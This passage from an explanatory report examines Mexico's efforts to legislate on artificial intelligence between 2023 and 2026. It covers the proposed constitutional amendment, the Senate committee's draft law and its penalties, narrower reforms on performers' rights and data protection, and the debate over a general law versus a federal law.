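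She has also worked on AI for climate and biodiversity, and the environment is now one of C Minds' main subjects, according to the World Economic Forum's *C Minds*. In this field, as in Jalisco, an organisation like hers can start with a specific problem and willing partners, without waiting for a national AI policy.

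## AI bills in Congress and federal policy from 2023 to 2026

A law could give Mexican AI policy some of the permanence that the 2018 strategy lacked, because a new government would need Congress to repeal it. Legislators have been introducing AI bills since 2023. By late November 2026 they had approved rules on a few uses of AI, but not the broad statute that leading members of several parties want.

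### How Congress would make an AI law

A deputy, a senator, a state congress or the president can introduce an initiative. The chamber that receives it sends it to committee, and the committee writes a report (*dictamen*) recommending what the full chamber should do. Many initiatives never receive one. If the chamber approves the text, the other chamber repeats the process, and the president then publishes the law or returns it with objections.

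Many legislators want to amend the constitution before passing a general law on AI. Article 73, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, does not mention AI. A general law also needs a constitutional basis for dividing tasks among the federation, the states and the municipalities. The Senate's AI committee therefore put the "constitutional outline" ahead of a general law in its plan for the legislature's second year, according to Vocero. One member, Yeidckol Polevnsky of the Labour Party, wanted to start on the law before each state wrote its own.

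In August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, deputy leader of the governing party Morena in the Chamber of Deputies, introduced such an amendment. It would give Congress an express power, in section XVII of Article 73, to pass laws on the use and implementation of AI systems, according to La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026). After that, she wanted to ask the state congresses for their views on a general law.

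A month earlier, the magazine Proceso had published an article arguing against this, reposted as Calibre800's *COMO REGULAR LA IA??* (2026). It argues that Congress can already pass a federal law on AI, because section XVII has let it legislate on information and communication technologies since 2013, and the Supreme Court allows constitutional terms to cover new realities. The power over commerce, for example, covers online shopping, which nobody foresaw in 1917. The article also argues that a general law would be a mistake, because it can only divide a power that the constitution already shares with the states, and the power over AI is purely federal.

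The first half of that argument is persuasive. The second holds only for the constitution as it stands, since an amendment could make AI a subject shared by Congress and the states. Jiménez's wording, as reported, does not clearly do so, because it confirms that Congress may pass laws on AI but does not mention the states. Its practical value may be in making it harder for companies to argue in court that Congress had exceeded its powers.

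An amendment needs two-thirds of the members present in each chamber and the approval of 17 state congresses. That is within the governing coalition's reach. In 2024 the Senate voted 86 to 40 to abolish seven autonomous bodies, including the telecoms regulator, Puntualizando reported. That was two votes more than the required two-thirds majority.

### The bills before April 2026

In a May 2023 bill, a deputy of the conservative National Action Party wrote that the 2018 policy report could be considered the starting point for a national AI strategy (Loyola, 2023).

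An October 2023 initiative proposed a Mexican Agency for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. Flores writes as if the agency already existed, with a national strategy among its tasks, but this is very probably a misreading of the initiative. In *AI laws and regulation in Mexico*, the law firm CMS found no AI law in force and no single regulator. Several bodies share supervision, including the consumer protection agency, the banking commission and the anti-corruption ministry, which has taken over data protection.

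Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, keeps a list of federal AI bills. Those up to March 2026 include the following:

| Date | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | National law regulating AI | Principles such as privacy by design; a National AI Centre |
| 22 April 2025 | Federal law on ethical, sovereign and inclusive AI | Classes of risk; a National AI Council; a platform for auditing algorithms |
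| 30 April 2025 | Penal code and copyright | Penalties for deceptive audiovisual content and misuse of facial data; copyright for some AI-assisted works |
| 11 February 2026 | AI systems under telecoms law | Banned practices; duties for high-risk systems, including some from abroad |
| 18 March 2026 | Labelling | Broadcasters and platforms to mark AI-generated content |
| 24 March 2026 | Consumer protection | Companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI; limits on AI-made advertising |

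The sponsors of the broad bills agreed that Mexico needed a new central body, but between 2023 and 2025 they variously proposed an agency, a centre and a council.

Two members of the Senate's AI committee also introduced their own bills during its work. Guerra (2025), of the Green Party, found it paradoxical that Mexico had used AI for six years without regulating it, even though one study put the country ahead in Latin America for the growth of AI companies. Ruiz (2026), of Morena, proposed a National AI Law and pointed to the strategies that Canada, Britain, France and Germany had announced between 2017 and 2019. She argued that a national strategy was urgent for competitiveness and for protecting rights. Her bill has the same date as the telecoms bill in the table, and the two may be the same text.

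Legislators have also missed their own deadlines. In August 2025, Congress expected a final committee report before the end of the next ordinary session, according to Vocero's *México avanza hacia ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025). Senators were still drafting more than a year later.

### The Senate committee's proposal

Rolando Zapata Bello of the opposition Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) chairs the Senate committee. He is not the Enrique Zapata who wrote with Gómez Mont. The committee held six thematic round tables in 2024 and 2025 and released a draft law in April 2026. El Cronista reports that the consultation behind the draft took ten months. Zapata Bello described 16 months of work with 72 specialists, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico gears up to regulate AI, with prison sentences for wrongful uses*. The two figures can both be right if the consultation was only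 part of the work.

The draft sorts offences into three grades: minor, serious and very serious. The very serious ones include:

- using AI for cognitive, political or electoral manipulation with aims contrary to democratic principles
- operating autonomous systems that can seriously harm people
- developing tools designed mainly for fraud, extortion or impersonation

Penalties range from a public reprimand through fines and suspensions to the permanent closure of a platform or service. Mexico News Daily also mentions prison sentences, which El Cronista does not list.

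A separate chapter on digital violence against women bans practices that cause serious harm to women or girls, whether the harm is intended or a foreseeable result of the design. Mexico News Daily's examples include altering images to humiliate or extort a woman and automating hate campaigns. The draft also forbids sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) without consent, and those showing minors regardless of consent. Another part protects "neurorights", which cover mental privacy and freedom of thought, against AI or devices that can interfere with mental processes.

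A National Authority on Artificial Intelligence would coordinate policy, certify systems, impose penalties and report each year on new risks. It would set up a National Advisory Council with members from government, business, universities and civil society, much the same mix as on the 2018 AI Subcommission. An observatory would look for algorithmic bias against women and vulnerable groups, and a national fund would pay for AI development. The draft also provides for a national AI strategy, according to Mexico News Daily.

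On paper, this would fix the main weaknesses of the 2018 strategy, which had no statute, no known budget and only one office to carry it out. But a fund can stay empty if the annual budget puts nothing into it. The same authority would coordinate policy, certify products and punish offenders, so it might have to penalise a company whose system it had approved.

The draft would also offer tax breaks, credit and guarantee funds for AI projects, add digital governance and neurorights to school lessons, and require federal, state and municipal offices to train their staff. Imposing duties on states and municipalities is a typical reason to choose a general law.

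Critics focused on the ban on manipulation. Víctor Ruiz, who runs the cybersecurity firm SILIKN, warned that, without precise definitions, authorities could interpret terms such as "cognitive manipulation" broadly. Zapata Bello replied that the draft "does not censor opinions or criticism" and does not penalise lawful political communication.

His reply does not resolve the difficulty. Suppose a party uses a language model to write to each voter separately, about pensions to one and crime to another. Campaigners have long done this by hand. Under the draft, the National Authority might have to decide whether the automated version was persuasion or manipulation, and could close a service if it decided on manipulation. Writing a test into the draft, such as whether the messages contain deliberate falsehoods or hide their sender, would protect speech better than the senator's assurance.

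El Cronista wrote that the Senate had presented the proposal, but it does not seem to have been formally introduced. Mexico News Daily reported that the bill would go to the Senate only after a period of discussion. On 21 October 2026 the committee was still developing it, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026). Zapata Bello said then that the committee was considering contributions from specialists and companies. He was speaking at an event named after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, where the company's representative in Mexico argued that American or Japanese rules would not necessarily suit the country. Senators have good reason to hear from companies like Anthropic, which would have to obey the law, but they have just as much reason to hear from people with no product to sell.

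### Sheinbaum's call for a debate and the plans in the Deputies

Claudia Sheinbaum, also of Morena, succeeded López Obrador in October 2024. Her government moved federal digital policy to a new Agency for Digital Transformation and Telecommunications. The Senate draft would make this agency the technical arm of the new system. El Cronista lists it among the bodies the draft would create, but it already existed, and the committee had named it as a training partner in its second-year plan.

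In mid-2026 Sheinbaum called for a debate on Mexico's technological future and the regulation of AI. Morena's deputies said they were ready, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. Claudia Rivera Vivanco asked her colleagues to start work on the committee report for her bill, which she had proposed a few weeks earlier and which included rules on privacy, transparency and corruption. Tribuna's *Kenia López Rabadán pide regular el uso de Inteligencia Artificial en menores* (2026) reported that López Rabadán, the president of the chamber, wanted a debate in the next session and was particularly concerned about children.

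Jiménez had outlined Morena's plan in June, according to La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (2026). The plan would merge earlier bills, including those of Ricardo Monreal and Eruviel Ávila. A human would always make the final decision, and people would have to be told if a decision based on AI might affect them. The plan included penalties but did not yet define them, and Jiménez promised to check the text for risks to free expression.

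These ideas resemble the General Principles of 2018, which told federal agencies to explain automated decisions and let people challenge them before human staff. Jiménez's plan would be binding, and her examples came from medicine and law, including judges' work. But a human decision is a weaker safeguard if an official approves a computer's ranking of grant applicants without examining it.

Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026) reported on 24 November that the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing a third text, and that the Mexican Academy of Communication had taken part in a discussion of the initiative. Twelve of the academy's members had also reviewed the Senate draft and made 58 proposals.

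In September a party group in the Chamber of Deputies promised to support Sheinbaum's call once the constitutional reform had passed, according to La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial en política* (2026). In mid-November Congress still hoped to regulate AI before the end of the year, but its ordinary session ends on 15 December. To pass a general law by then, Congress would have to approve the constitutional amendment, get it ratified by the states, agree on a text and pass it in both chambers within a few weeks. A federal law under the existing powers would be quicker but would still leave little time to reconcile the drafts.

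### Narrow rules and state laws

Congress has moved faster on specific problems. Amendments to labour and copyright law, enacted on 14 May 2026, protect performers by requiring an actor's contract to state the conditions and pay for any use of the actor's image or voice through AI. Some kinds of cloning also require a written agreement beforehand.

In November the Senate approved a data protection reform by 96 votes to none and sent it to the Deputies (Robles de la Rosa, 2026, *Aprueba Senado protección a datos personas en ámbito digital*). The reform introduces the concept of "effective anonymisation" to prevent re-identification. A hospital may remove names from its records before sharing them, for example, but a program may still identify the patients by comparing their dates of birth, districts and appointment times with other data. If the Deputies agree, enforcement will probably fall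 to the anti-corruption ministry, part of a government that itself holds enormous amounts of personal data.

A reform of industrial property law and the penal code caused more argument. The Senate passed it, and the Deputies had received it by early October. It creates an offence involving unauthorised digital replicas of the government's graphic identity, such as its logos. Opponents called it the "anti-meme law". In *Una semana clave para la innovación y las libertades*, the columnist Frida Gómez (2026) considered it a law against digital fraud but acknowledged the dispute over free expression. The reform's effect on expression will depend on whether the offence requires an intention to deceive. That requirement would distinguish fraud, such as a fake ministry page that collects bank details, from political speech, such as a satirical poster with the same logo.

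Such measures are easier to pass because they change statutes that courts or agencies already enforce. They need no new authority or constitutional amendment.

By August 2026, state congresses had also received about 200 AI initiatives and approved 39, but only two states had defined AI in law, according to El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026). Polevnsky's worry that each state would set its own rules was therefore reasonable. If a state law punishes the use of "artificial intelligence" to fake a photograph but does not define the term, a defendant can argue that an ordinary editing program does not count.

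### A broad law, a limited law or a strategy first

Supporters of a general law want common rules that also give the states a role. Flores Alcántara (2026), in *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, argued for such a law through cooperative federalism, provided that Congress takes care to respect the constitution, because AI can affect fundamental rights. State and municipal governments run police forces, schools and clinics, so a law that covered only federal offices and companies would miss many decisions that matter to citizens.

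The Proceso article favours a short federal law with a definition of AI that fits international standards, duties graded by risk, clear responsibilities for developers and users, rights against automated decisions, and federal supervision. The states would continue to punish people who use AI to commit ordinary crimes. For example, federal rules would govern the company that makes an image generator, while a state prosecutor could pursue someone who used it for blackmail. The article's best point is that the same model is used across the whole country, so 32 sets of definitions, authorities and penalties could place incompatible demands on it.

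Congress could set uniform federal rules for developers and still give state governments duties. It could regulate the technology in a federal law and use a general law only for how public bodies at each level buy and use AI. The Senate draft puts almost everything into one text, which gives opponents more to object to and makes delay more likely.

In *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?*, José Ramón López-Portillo (2026) warned that a hasty law could do as much harm as having no rules. He favoured an independent body with resources, clear powers and academic support. Creating one would go against recent policy, since the 2024 reform abolished the autonomous regulators for telecoms and data protection.

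Others think regulation is not the main gap. In September, specialists told the news agency EFE (ABC Color, 2026) that Mexico still had no national vision of what role it wanted to play in AI or how to develop its own capabilities and applications. A law banning harmful systems would not by itself determine which research to fund or which public services would benefit most from AI. But people harmed by automated decisions or deepfakes need remedies now, before a complete strategy is ready.

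Zapata Bello wants both an AI law and a national AI strategy. At the close of a seminar on AI and national development, he called them "two different instruments", the first a legal norm and the second an executive document, according to Vocero. The strategy would bring government, companies, universities and civil society into a common policy. He described the planned law as essential, elemental and basic, but that description hardly fits the draft, which includes tax incentives, neurorights and an observatory.

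The separation makes sense because a strategy needs revising more often than a statute. But the 2018 strategy was an executive document, and senators can only offer such a document to the president, who decides whether to carry it out. If the law required every government to publish a strategy, fund it and report on its progress, a future president could change the plan but would find it harder to let it lapse without explanation.
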